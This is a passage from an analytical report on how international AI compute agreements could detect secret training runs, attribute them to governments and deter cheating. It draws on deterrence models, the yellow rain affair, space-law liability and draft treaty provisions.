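Denial becomes useful after an alarm, mainly because it gives the state more time. Suppose the verifier raises the alarm on day 40 of the 90-day run. If State B's denial led to 50 days of argument while the chips kept running, the company would finish the model. State B could then copy it, and a later finding of guilt could not undo the training.

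But a government that denied the run would have trouble using the model openly. If State B sold access to it or published its results, outsiders would ask how a country that kept to the limit had built it. A government that wanted the model for secret uses, such as military planning or cyber operations, would lose much less by having to deny that it existed.

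## What does doubt about responsibility do to deterrence and trust?

A government considering a hidden training run will weigh the model's value against the penalty it expects. If it can probably deny the run successfully, it expects a smaller penalty. Doubt also affects governments that never meant to cheat, because they have to decide how far to rely on an agreement when nobody can explain some of the alarms.

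### A cheat that fears exposure

Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, takes its theory of deterrence from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell studied how parties that distrust one another can calculate something together without revealing their private data. Cryptographers had mostly assumed an adversary that either follows the rules while trying to learn what it can or is willing to break any rule. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it expects not to get caught. They thought this described many companies and governments, which could not risk the embarrassment of exposure.

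Protecting against a covert adversary takes far fewer resources than protecting against one that doesn't mind exposure. In one method, a party has to send an encrypted program and might send a false one. The recipient asks for two encrypted copies, opens one at random to check it, and uses the other. If the sender has falsified one copy, the recipient has a 50% chance of catching it. With ten copies, nine of which the recipient opens, the chance is 90%.

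Cankaya applies this to compute. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A covert cheat has to stay hidden every time, whereas a state that attacked the monitoring system openly could try as often as it liked. The verifier can therefore add layers of random checks until the risk of detection is too high.

However, Aumann and Lindell's guarantee depends on a condition that would be hard to meet under a compute agreement. Their protocols must be "detection accurate", meaning they almost never identify an honest party as a cheat. Otherwise, a party caught cheating could blame an anomaly in the protocol. Aumann and Lindell considered the excuse that a computer had crashed, and answered that parties can save their work to disk at each step and resume later. A crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment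 would look very suspicious. Their protocols also identify the same cheat to every honest party, whereas an alarm in State C would identify a data centre but not a government.

*PRETTINESS* (2026), a design for a server that manages people's digital attributes, makes the condition stricter. It assumes that the server will not cheat if its users could prove the cheating to a third party, such as a judge. Such proof is closer to what an accuser would need under a compute agreement.

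### How much attribution does deterrence need?

Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 to a government, in whatever units it uses to compare gains and losses, and the penalty for a violation is 20. If the verifier detects 90% of such runs and always identifies the government responsible, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the government should expect to lose more than it gains by cheating.

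If investigators can attribute only 40% of the runs they detect, the expected penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.4 × 20 = 7.2, which is less than the gain from cheating. To raise the expected penalty to 10, they would have to attribute 10 ÷ 18, or about 56%, of detected runs. With attribution still at 40%, even perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 8, so better sensors alone would not be enough.

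The members could increase the penalty instead. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on fraud in supply chains, gives two formulas for the minimum penalty. If p is the chance of punishment and g is the gain, a cheat that keeps its gain even when punished needs to face a penalty of more than:

g ÷ p

If punishment also takes away the gain, the penalty only has to exceed:

(1 − p) × g ÷ p

With a gain of 10 and a 36% chance of punishment (0.9 × 0.4), the penalty must exceed about 27.8 to deter the government if it would keep its model, or about 17.8 if it would lose it. The penalty of 20 would therefore work if the members could also take the model away. But the government could have copied the model by then, so the higher figure is more realistic.

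Both formulas assume a government that decides once and is neutral about risk, treating a 50% chance of losing 20 as equivalent to a certain loss of 10. *ECO/CPO-DAG* points out that risk aversion and repeated dealings strengthen deterrence, while a gain worth more than the single transaction weakens it. A leading AI model could easily be worth more than its owner expected when training began.

### Why weaker proof is not a simple cure

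If investigators can rarely prove who was responsible for a violation, members could agree to punish on weaker evidence. This would penalize more violators, but also more innocent governments.

Suppose the lower standard raises the chance of punishment from 36% to 50% for a government that cheats and from zero to 20% for one that complies. The cheating government now expects to lose 0.5 × 20 = 10, which cancels out its gain. But the compliant government expects to lose 0.2 × 20 = 4 without gaining anything, so cheating is still the better choice by 4.

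What deters a government is the difference that cheating makes to its chance of punishment:

deterrent = (chance of punishment if it cheats − chance if it complies) × penalty

In this example, the deterrent is (0.5 − 0.2) × 20 = 6, which is less than both the gain of 10 and the deterrent of 7.2 under the stricter standard. With these stakes, the two chances have to differ by more than 50 percentage points for the deterrent to exceed the gain. Weaker proof would help if it raised them to, say, 60% and 5%, which would make the deterrent 11.

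A government that risks an undeserved penalty of 20 every time something goes wrong also has less reason to join the agreement at all.

### A model with several suspects

The calculations so far have involved one government at a time, whereas *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential culprits who know that attribution is unreliable. It was written with cyber attacks in mind, but "attack" can be read as a violation and "defender" as the members who would punish it.

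In the model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may point to one of them or suggest that no attack happened, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It benefits from punishing the right attacker but is worse off if it punishes the wrong one, so it retaliates only if it is confident enough about who attacked.

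The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give a real example of each:

- **False alarm.** In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to run a test.
- **Detection failure.** While the Stuxnet program was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians thought the cause was faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage.
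- **Misidentification.** In 1998, the US Defense Department initially blamed Iraq for break-ins to its computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

When investigators might blame the wrong state, one suspect's willingness to cheat can affect another's. Suppose investigators find a large hidden run and consider States B and D equally likely to be behind it. If State B becomes three times as likely to cheat, the same evidence makes it 75% likely to be the culprit and State D only 25%. State D then has less to fear from an investigation, so it is more tempted to cheat too. Baliga and colleagues say such a state can "hide behind" a more aggressive one.

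Some states deliberately make their attacks look like another state's. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers prefer to imitate a state that is already aggressive, or one whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against such a state is more convincing. A government that made its own computing unusually easy to trace might therefore be more attractive to frame.

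A defender should therefore not focus only on the states it usually suspects. Wolitzky told MIT News that if America's first instinct after every cyber attack were to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. A compute agreement in which the United States and China watched only each other would have the same weakness.

### When better information weakens deterrence

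Several improvements in the defender's information always strengthen deterrence in the model. Reducing false alarms makes each remaining alarm more convincing. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can attribute the additional attacks as reliably as the others. The defender may even be better off missing an attack than detecting it without enough confidence to punish the attacker, because an attack of uncertain origin casts doubt on the evidence against everyone else.

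Detecting more attacks can backfire if it is hard to tell who carried out the newly detected ones. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran detects two-thirds of Israeli attacks, and those it detects always look Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to look Saudi, look Israeli or go unnoticed. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. An attack that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

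Iran then acquires better sensors, which detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. The chance that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi drops from 100% to 38%, so Iran stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Since some of its attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli falls to 62%, and it stops retaliating for those as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia end up attacking whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates.

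A sensor that revealed more hidden training in rented data centres without showing who had rented the chips could have the same effect.

Looking for conclusive proof can backfire too. In another example, the United States suspects only North Korea, but doesn't know whether an attack happened at all. North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. A suspicious signal appears in three-quarters of attacks, and also a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The United States then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. Another half of attacks produce the suspicious signal without the code. The signal alone is now less convincing, because a real attack might have revealed the code. If North Korea attacked as often as before, the probability that a signal without the code came from an attack would fall from 50% to 40%. The United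 States therefore becomes more reluctant to retaliate without the code, and North Korea attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

Investigators of compute violations could face this problem if they became good at finding payments from ministries. Finding a payment would make a case much stronger, but any case without one would be weaker than before.

Baliga and colleagues do not conclude that ignorance is better, since more information would always make retaliation more accurate if the attackers' behaviour stayed the same. The harm comes from attackers who know roughly what the defender can detect and adjust to it. Under a compute agreement, the inspected state would know a good deal about what can be detected, because it would have to approve most of the monitoring equipment.

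The defender can also deter more attacks by committing in advance to retaliate after certain signals. Without a commitment, it decides after the attack, when deterrence has already failed and punishing the wrong state would only harm the defender. Committing reduces attacks by every potential attacker. Yet the best policy may be to retaliate less often after especially ambiguous signals than it would without the commitment, because attacks are now rarer and such a signal is more likely to be a false alarm. Adding a milder penalty can weaken deterrence if the defender, whenever it has doubts, uses it instead of the severe one it would otherwise have imposed.

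*The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky) recommends acting firmly when the information is good and accepting that a country can't deter or answer every attack. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker with noisy signals about its ability to retaliate.

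All these models have a single defender, and Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would want to punish any attacker it could identify with certainty. The members of a compute agreement would have to decide together, and some might refuse to punish an ally whatever the evidence. Deterrence would then be weaker than in the model, even with the same sensors.

### How unexplained alarms reduce trust

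Doubt can damage an agreement even if nobody is cheating. A government that discounts unexplained alarms in public may still worry about them in private. Suppose State A thinks it would lose 30 by falling behind a rival's secret model, but could avoid this loss by spending 5 on preparations, such as reserving chips or keeping a training team ready. Preparing is worthwhile if State A thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is more than 5 ÷ 30, or about 17%. If it needs to be 75% sure before making an accusation, it will hedge without accusing anybody at any probability between 17% and 75%. Its rival may notice the preparations and start hedging too.

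Critics at home can use the unexplained alarms to argue for stricter checks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could follow. Stricter checks expose more secrets, so the inspected state fears spying and restricts access. The restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, which gives the critics a reason to demand even more access.

Daley bases this partly on negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would provide reassurance, but they would also create opportunities for espionage. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, and neither followed from the science. The treaty the two countries signed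 later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification.

The fear of spying through inspections had a real basis, even if it also served as an excuse. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's territory to reduce fears of a surprise attack. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* points out that the United States then had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where they were, which the flights would have supplied.

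Demands for inspection can also be insincere. SIPRI cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the first strategic arms talks. President Nixon told him to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish such a demand from one made out of genuine concern about verification.

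Compute monitoring could reveal a lot even if inspectors never saw a model. Daley notes that a series of simple compliance reports might disclose the pace of a laboratory's experiments, while records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from the stored data. Better analysis would help the verifier detect violations, but it might also make a state less willing to share information.

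Daley proposes what he calls filterability. Monitoring would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it unproven against another government's intelligence services, and expects it to slow the loop rather than stop it.

### Distrust of a state and distrust of the system

An unexplained alarm can make a government suspect the inspected state, the monitoring system, or both. Suppose State A initially sees a 10% chance that State B is hiding a training programme and a 10% chance that the sensors are much less reliable than their makers claim. For simplicity, we assume that at most one of these is true. The probability of an alarm is 90% if either is true and 5% if neither is.

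| Explanation | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State B is hiding a programme | 10% | 41% |
| The sensors are unreliable | 10% | 41% |
| Neither | 80% | 18% |

State A now has serious doubts about both State B and the sensors, and it can't determine from the alarm alone which is at fault. If engineers then tested the sensors thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the chance that State B was cheating would rise to about 69%. If they found the sensors faulty, State A would have no more reason to suspect State B than it had before the alarm, but it would have to reconsider every alarm from those sensors and every period when they raised none.

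The two kinds of distrust also need different remedies. More access to State B's data centres might show that State B was not cheating, but it would not help if State A thought the inspectors' equipment was defective. Even perfect sensors would not reassure a government that expected State B to cheat somewhere the sensors could not reach.

Distrust of the monitoring system also spreads more widely than distrust of one state, because the same equipment monitors every member. Roberts (2001) thought that several unresolved compliance problems threatened the future of the whole arms-control regime.

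### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons made by fungi to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. He said the United States had physical evidence from the region. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) explains that the accusation implied violations of the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

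Refugees from Laos, most of them Hmong, had described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people bleed and vomit. Some handed in leaves with yellow spots, and laboratories reported finding poisons called trichothecenes in several samples. Defectors said that Soviet advisers had helped with chemical weapons. According to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008), two American reports listed about 400 alleged attacks, none of them witnessed by a Western observer.

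In January 1982, four months after Haig's speech, a scientist at Britain's chemical defence laboratory examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mainly pollen. American investigators had had such samples since 1979. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 and found mostly pollen in every one. American officials then suggested that the Soviet Union had added pollen to help the poison stay in people's lungs, and one called it a "clever mixture".

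Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, which would be odd for a weapon made in the Soviet Union. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, had a simpler explanation, because he recognised the spots as bee faeces. In March 1984, he, Matthew Meselson and a Thai colleague watched bees near Chiang Mai leave their nests and cover an acre or more with yellow spots within minutes. An American government team saw similar showers the following month, including one that fell on the team's doctor. Refugees who had reported chemical attacks identified spots of bee faeces as the poison when researchers showed them samples.

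Meselson and Robinson conclude that the evidence does not support any use of chemical or biological weapons beyond riot-control agents. They were leading critics of the accusation. Tucker, who was not, describes the case as still controversial. He mentions defectors' statements and press reports of intercepted messages, and bee droppings would not account for either. But the pollen findings came from several governments' laboratories, including America's, while outsiders can't check most of the secret intelligence. At a minimum, the yellow spots were not evidence of a weapon, and the accusation had relied heavily on them.

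The Soviet Union denied the yellow rain allegations. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson 1987) reports that the United States nevertheless included the charge in the president's 1984 report on Soviet treaty violations and repeated it in 1987. The United States had not withdrawn it by 2001 (Tucker 2001).

The Soviet Union really was breaking the 1972 convention by running a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. By concentrating on yellow rain, the United States made a charge that Soviet officials may have been able to deny honestly. This focus probably also made people more sceptical of better-founded accusations, though it is hard to say by how much.

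Haig could have waited for the international investigation that the UN General Assembly had approved in December 1980, by 78 votes to 17 with 36 abstentions. The equivalent under a compute agreement would be to accuse State B on the basis of power readings and then find that a permitted job produces the same pattern. State B's next denial would be more believable, including to governments that had supported the accusation.

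### Can states live with some doubt?

Some writers think that an agreement can survive unresolved questions as long as any violation that escapes detection is too small to matter. Cankaya's draft aims for a system in which evasion is either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential". Daley argues that nobody can prove that cheating never happens, so the parties should be explicit about the remaining uncertainty and concentrate on detecting serious cheating early enough to respond.

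The deterrence calculation supports this up to a point. Suppose a small violation is worth 0.5 to the cheat, and the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting it. With a penalty of 20, investigators need to attribute 25% of detected cases to make the violation unprofitable, compared with 56% for the large run. Even if they attribute fewer, the cheat gains little. Members could therefore leave many small anomalies unexplained without giving anyone a good reason to cheat.

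It is hard to decide what counts as a small violation. A cheat might repeat a small violation many times, and a training run of a size that was harmless when the parties signed might produce a dangerous model a few years later, as training methods improve. Daley adds that models can gain capabilities by using more compute to answer questions, without a new training run, so the agreement would have to change what it monitors. The parties would need to revise the threshold regularly, and every revision would give critics another chance to call the agreement unverifiable.

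How much doubt is tolerable also depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Daley thinks states might accept limited monitoring if a temporary lead in AI gave no lasting advantage, but that a leading state expecting a durable monopoly would have little reason to take part. In the example with a penalty of 20 and a 90% chance of detection, a state would gain from a secret run worth more than 18 even if investigators correctly attributed every violation they found.

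## How could an agreement reduce the need to prove who was responsible?

Even with good monitoring, a government can benefit from a secret training run if investigators can rarely show that it was responsible. The members of a compute agreement could try to improve the investigations. They could also write the rules so that less depends on proving who was responsible.

An accusation is more likely to be true when it depends on fewer claims. In the earlier estimates for the run in State C, the verifier was 95% sure that the run broke the limit, 85% sure that the company from State B was the user, and 60% sure that State B's government had directed it.

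| Accusation | What the accuser has to show | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| State B's government directed the run | The run broke the limit, the company was the user, and the government directed it | 48% |
| State B must answer for its company | The run broke the limit and the company was the user | 81% |
| State C must answer for its territory | The run broke the limit | 95% |
| State C refused an inspection | Inspectors made a valid request and State C turned it down | Close to 100% |

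As before, these figures assume that dropping one claim leaves the others unchanged. The evidence about the run is the same in the first three rows, and nobody knows any more about who ordered it. The drawback of making accusations easier is that members may punish a state for something it neither ordered nor knew about.

### Answering for private companies

General international law rarely holds a state responsible for what a private company does on its own, but a treaty can make the state responsible. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each member internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. Article VI was a compromise with the Soviet Union, which had wanted to keep private companies out of space.

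A 1972 convention added a rule that a state must pay for damage on the ground caused by any space object that it launches, or that anyone launches from its territory, even if the state was not at fault. When the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to show that anyone had been careless. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

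One space launch closely resembles the invented case. In January 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies put four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. On the usual reading of Article VI, the United States was responsible for the satellites even though a private company had acted abroad without its permission. The regulator later fined Swarm $900,000.

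A compute agreement could make each member answerable for any training run on its territory or by its companies. State B and State C would then both have to answer for the run. The territorial rule would be harder to evade, because once the verifier has found a data centre, it is clear which state it is in. The user's nationality depends on who owns the user, and a government could rent the chips through a company registered elsewhere. Nationality can be debatable even without any concealment, as with RiCloud AI, the Californian company with a parent in Shenzhen.

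MIRI's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does not include such a clause. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to progress towards AI that is smarter than humans at every mental task. Each member would promise not to carry out training runs above 10²⁴ operations and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. A government deceived by one of its companies could argue that it had not permitted the training run. Wording like that of Article VI would rule out this argument.

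Scher and colleagues drafted the rules on banned research more carefully. They consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and they worded the ban so that each state has to prevent its own part of the work.

### Duties to report

Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help show whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a government is behind a company's violation. The provider and the host government are closer to the machines than an international verifier, so they should usually notice a violation sooner. Suspicion then falls on whoever they report, or on them if they report nothing. Banks have a similar duty to report suspicious payments, and a regulator can fine a bank for not reporting them even if it can't prove that the bank was helping criminals.

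A host's failure to report such a run is stronger evidence of complicity when an uninvolved host would probably have noticed it. If uninvolved hosts would notice and report 70% of these runs before the verifier raised an alarm, and complicit hosts would report 10%, silence would be three times as likely from a complicit host (90% against 30%). If uninvolved hosts would notice and report only 20%, silence would be only about 1.1 times as likely from a complicit host. A firm without a power probe like Kimpson's might notice very little, so the agreement would have to require hosts to install such equipment and report what they detect with it.

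A provider's report about its customer is also weaker evidence once providers know how the verifier will interpret it, because a complicit provider that expected to be exposed could rush to report its customer. The agreement's members could give more weight to reports made before the alarm, while still checking them against payment and login records.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a reporting system for American export controls. Twice a year, cloud providers would report each customer's total computing to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor, supported by billing and usage records. Customers could evade a limit by dividing their work among providers, so the paper also proposes a platform where providers share information. In the earlier example of four providers that each host a quarter of the run, the platform would combine the four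 jobs into a total of 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

But a 90-day run could start and finish between two reports. The totals would also show which customer used the computing but not what for, because the tenant in State C might use about as much to serve users as to train a model. Such reports would be most useful for tracing the customer after another source had revealed the violation.

MIRI's draft would require members to report training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before they start, and to report and halt any larger run they discover. Under an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members would also update a register of their larger clusters every 90 days, with locations and serial numbers where available, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state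 could not explain missing chips by saying that they had failed and been scrapped.

A verifier could establish all of these violations from paperwork and a site visit. If inspectors found 10,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse, they would not need to know what anyone planned to do with them.

### Treating refusal as a violation

A state can make a violation impossible to prove by keeping inspectors out. Baker and colleagues note that the agreement's members could respond by presuming any state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, or by making the refusal itself a violation.

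The IAEA relied on something close to the presumption in its case against North Korea. In 1992, its inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. The agency asked to visit two more sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. Under North Korea's agreement with the agency, the agency's board could act because inspectors were unable to verify that no plutonium had been diverted to weapons, without having to prove that any had been. The board declared North Korea non-compliant on 1 April and took the case to the UN Security Council.

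*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this case as a model for compute, because the discrepancies led to North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to sanctions. This account makes the outcome sound quicker and more successful than it was. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended it in June, and left in 2003. Although the rule produced a verdict within two months, the Security Council didn't impose sanctions until 13 years later, in 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb.

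A rule on refusal is fair only if innocent states can reasonably grant the access requested. Most would refuse to open their ministries' files, but access to a data centre under agreed safeguards is a much smaller request. If 5% of innocent states and 60% of guilty ones refused it, a guilty state would be 12 times as likely to refuse as an innocent one. The agreement would therefore need to define exactly where inspectors may go and what they may see. Iran's argument with the IAEA over the Karaj workshop was partly about whether their agreement covered that building.

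The penalty for refusing also has to be at least as severe as the penalty for an oversized run, or a guilty state would always refuse. For the same reason, some countries punish drivers who refuse a breath test about as heavily as drunk drivers.

### Dealing with the machines first

Port inspectors often face hidden ownership too. A ship may belong to a shell company in one country, fly the flag of a second and carry a crew from a third. If inspectors find it unsafe, they can detain it until somebody repairs it, whoever the real owner is.

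The members could treat a data centre in the same way, by stopping the machines first and determining blame later. Under MIRI's draft, the technical staff could pause a declared training run that showed worrying signs, and the governing council could require a violator to give up hardware. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further by requiring chips to stay off, even without a violation or an alarm, if existing methods could not give enough assurance that they were doing only permitted work. Inspectors would check that the chips stayed off.

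Stopping a run early can also make up for poor attribution. In the earlier deterrence example, a secret run was worth 10, investigators detected 90% of runs, and the expected penalty was 7.2, which was too low to deter the government. If members stopped half of the detected runs before they produced a useful model, the government would finish only 55% of its runs. Its expected gain would fall to 5.5, so the same penalty would be enough to deter it.

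This assumes that an interrupted run is worthless, which may be too optimistic. In the invented case, the run passes the limit on day 29, so a pause on day 40 leaves a partly trained model that already breaks the rule. Its owner may have copied it elsewhere. Removing the chips would not recover the copy, but requiring operators to keep saved models under joint seal might prevent the copying.

The remedy may also hurt the wrong party. The local firm would lose all the hardware in State C, worth roughly $310 million at Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 chips. State B's company, which only rented the chips, would lose its unfinished model and some of its $43 million in rent. The remedy would give firms that rent out chips a strong reason to check their customers, but it would be harsh on a firm that had checked and been deceived.

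### A standing commission

Deciding what an alarm means is partly a political judgement. *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a 1985 SIPRI book by the physicist Allan Krass, describes how politics can distort the evidence. Junior intelligence analysts pass on almost everything, for fear of missing a signal. Their superiors don't want to annoy decision makers with weak reports, so they tend to pass on what fits existing beliefs. In the 1970s, this filtering helped to confirm the American view that the Soviet Union was essentially complying with its agreements. Under Ronald Reagan, officials interpreted similar ambiguities as widespread cheating.

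A compute agreement could give the technical question to one body and the political response to another. Experts would report what the machines did, how certain they were of their findings, and which explanations they could not rule out. Governments would then decide how to respond. The chemical weapons investigations in Syria divided the work in a similar way.

Experts and diplomats also need a place to discuss ambiguous findings before anyone makes a public accusation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private, for this purpose in 1972. In March 1976, the Soviet side acknowledged there that it was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and it kept its promise to finish by June. Krass, quoted by Baker and colleagues, wrote that such a commission's purpose "must be entirely on the side of preserving agreements".

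Privacy matters most when a government may not have known what its people were doing. SIPRI warns against public accusations if subordinates may have acted by mistake or without permission. Governments don't like to admit incompetence or insubordination, so when accused publicly they will usually defend the culprits instead of quietly correcting the problem. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. If local officials in State B had helped the company in a similar way, a private warning might get the run stopped sooner than a public accusation at the United Nations.

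But a commission devoted to preserving the agreement may be too patient with a cheat. SIPRI gives the example of a large Soviet radar that looked to American analysts like part of a banned missile defence system, but which the Soviet Union could say was for tracking objects in space. This was evidently the radar near Krasnoyarsk. The United States raised the issue in the commission in 1983, but the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit that the radar violated the treaty until 1989. The delay did limited harm because a radar takes years to build, whereas a training run can be over in 90 days.

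The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could carry some of these exchanges, but a commission would also need its own experts and access to monitoring data.

### Five steps after an alarm

Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The table applies them to the alarm in State C on day 40. The conditions for ending each step are suggestions.

| Step | What the verifier would do | What would end the step |
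|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Ask the local firm and its tenant for complete logs | The logs pass re-runs and account for the electricity used, or the deadline passes |
| Focused investigation | Re-run many more samples, add sensors and interview staff | Engineers reproduce the pattern with permitted work, or a different kind of evidence confirms training |
| More intrusive checks | Have people, not just automated tests, examine the code and data | Inspectors establish what ran, or somebody refuses access |
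| Precautionary pause | Switch off the chips and seal the logs and saved models | The tenant shows that its work was permitted, the members find a violation, or a time limit expires |
| Partial penalty | Impose part of the penalty for a proven violation | New evidence clears the state or justifies the full penalty |

Both sides spend time and money on a focused investigation. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it gives the inspected state a reason to keep good records and avoid another investigation.

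The inspected side loses more secrecy as checks become more intrusive. An automated test might normally reveal only whether the work complied. It could instead release a few kilobytes of data, which is far too little to contain a large model but enough to leak an algorithm. If people had to look at the code, the inspected side's own employees could review it first, and the verifier's staff would see it only if doubts remained.

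The partial penalty is meant for a state that commits many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. If the full penalty was 20 and the charge against State B's government was 48% likely to be true, the members might impose a penalty of 9.6, which is 48% of 20. But an innocent State B would receive the same penalty as a guilty one. Baliga and colleagues' warning about mild penalties also applies here.

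Taking the steps in order would delay the pause too long for a fast violation. If clarification takes five days and the next two steps take two weeks each, the pause would begin on day 73, with about four-fifths of the run complete. For a large run that may still be going on, a short pause during the investigation would make more sense. However, Baker and colleagues describe the pause as an emergency measure for extreme cases, so they may not intend the steps as a strict sequence.

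### What MIRI's draft would do about a violation

MIRI's draft sets much shorter deadlines than older treaties. A member accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. At the speed assumed in the invented case, the chips would complete another 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in five days, more than the draft allows for a whole training run.

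If the explanation failed, the complaint would go to an executive council, which at first would include only the United States and China. Either could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search anyone leaving. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

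However, an inspection requires both council members to agree, and a finding of violation presumably would too. If State B were China or the United States, it could block both an inspection in State C and any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. That rule has had little practical effect, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

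*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposed a 15-member council with no such veto. The council would include the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a majority could approve an inspection or find a violation. The later draft may be more acceptable to Washington and Beijing, but it would be least useful against them.

Each of the two powers could instead rely on its own investigation. Under the later draft, both would run independent verification programmes, with access to everything the technical staff receive. The draft also allows any member, as a last resort, to take "protective actions" ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The member would need "credible evidence" that a state "or other actor" was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. The member would not have to prove that a government was behind the work,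 because the action would be against the facility.

The earlier version also removes the question of intent, by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Together, these rules would greatly reduce the proof needed to justify the most dangerous possible response. The council would review each action afterwards and could reprimand a member that had abused the rule. Under the later draft, a council member that had carried out an attack could apparently veto its own reprimand.

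Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Weak hosts and framed rivals

State C may be a small country with a few data centres and no experts of its own. If it is held responsible for every run on its territory, it pays for State B's violation. The 1972 space convention offers a partial solution. Under it, a state that has paid compensation for damage from a joint launch can claim some of the money back from the other states involved. State C could pay first and then recover the money from State B. The two governments would still have to argue about who was responsible, but the other members would not have to wait for the result.

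The agreement could also reduce State C's penalty if it had reported the run promptly, stopped it and preserved the records. This would reward the behaviour that helps investigators most. But a government that had secretly helped the tenant could also get the lighter penalty, as long as it reported the run before anyone else did.

A state is easier to frame if it must answer for everything its companies do. Under ordinary law, a rival that wanted to frame State B would have to fake an order from State B's government. Under the stricter rule, the rival could set up a company in State B, rent chips in State C for $43 million and train an oversized model. The rival would keep the model while State B was penalized. Letting State B defend itself by proving it was framed would help, but State B would then have to attribute a covert act to a foreign government.

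It seems sensible to combine broad liability with mild consequences. Stopping the run, removing the chips and tightening checks on a state's companies would do limited damage if the state had been framed. Heavy sanctions could still require evidence that the government was involved.

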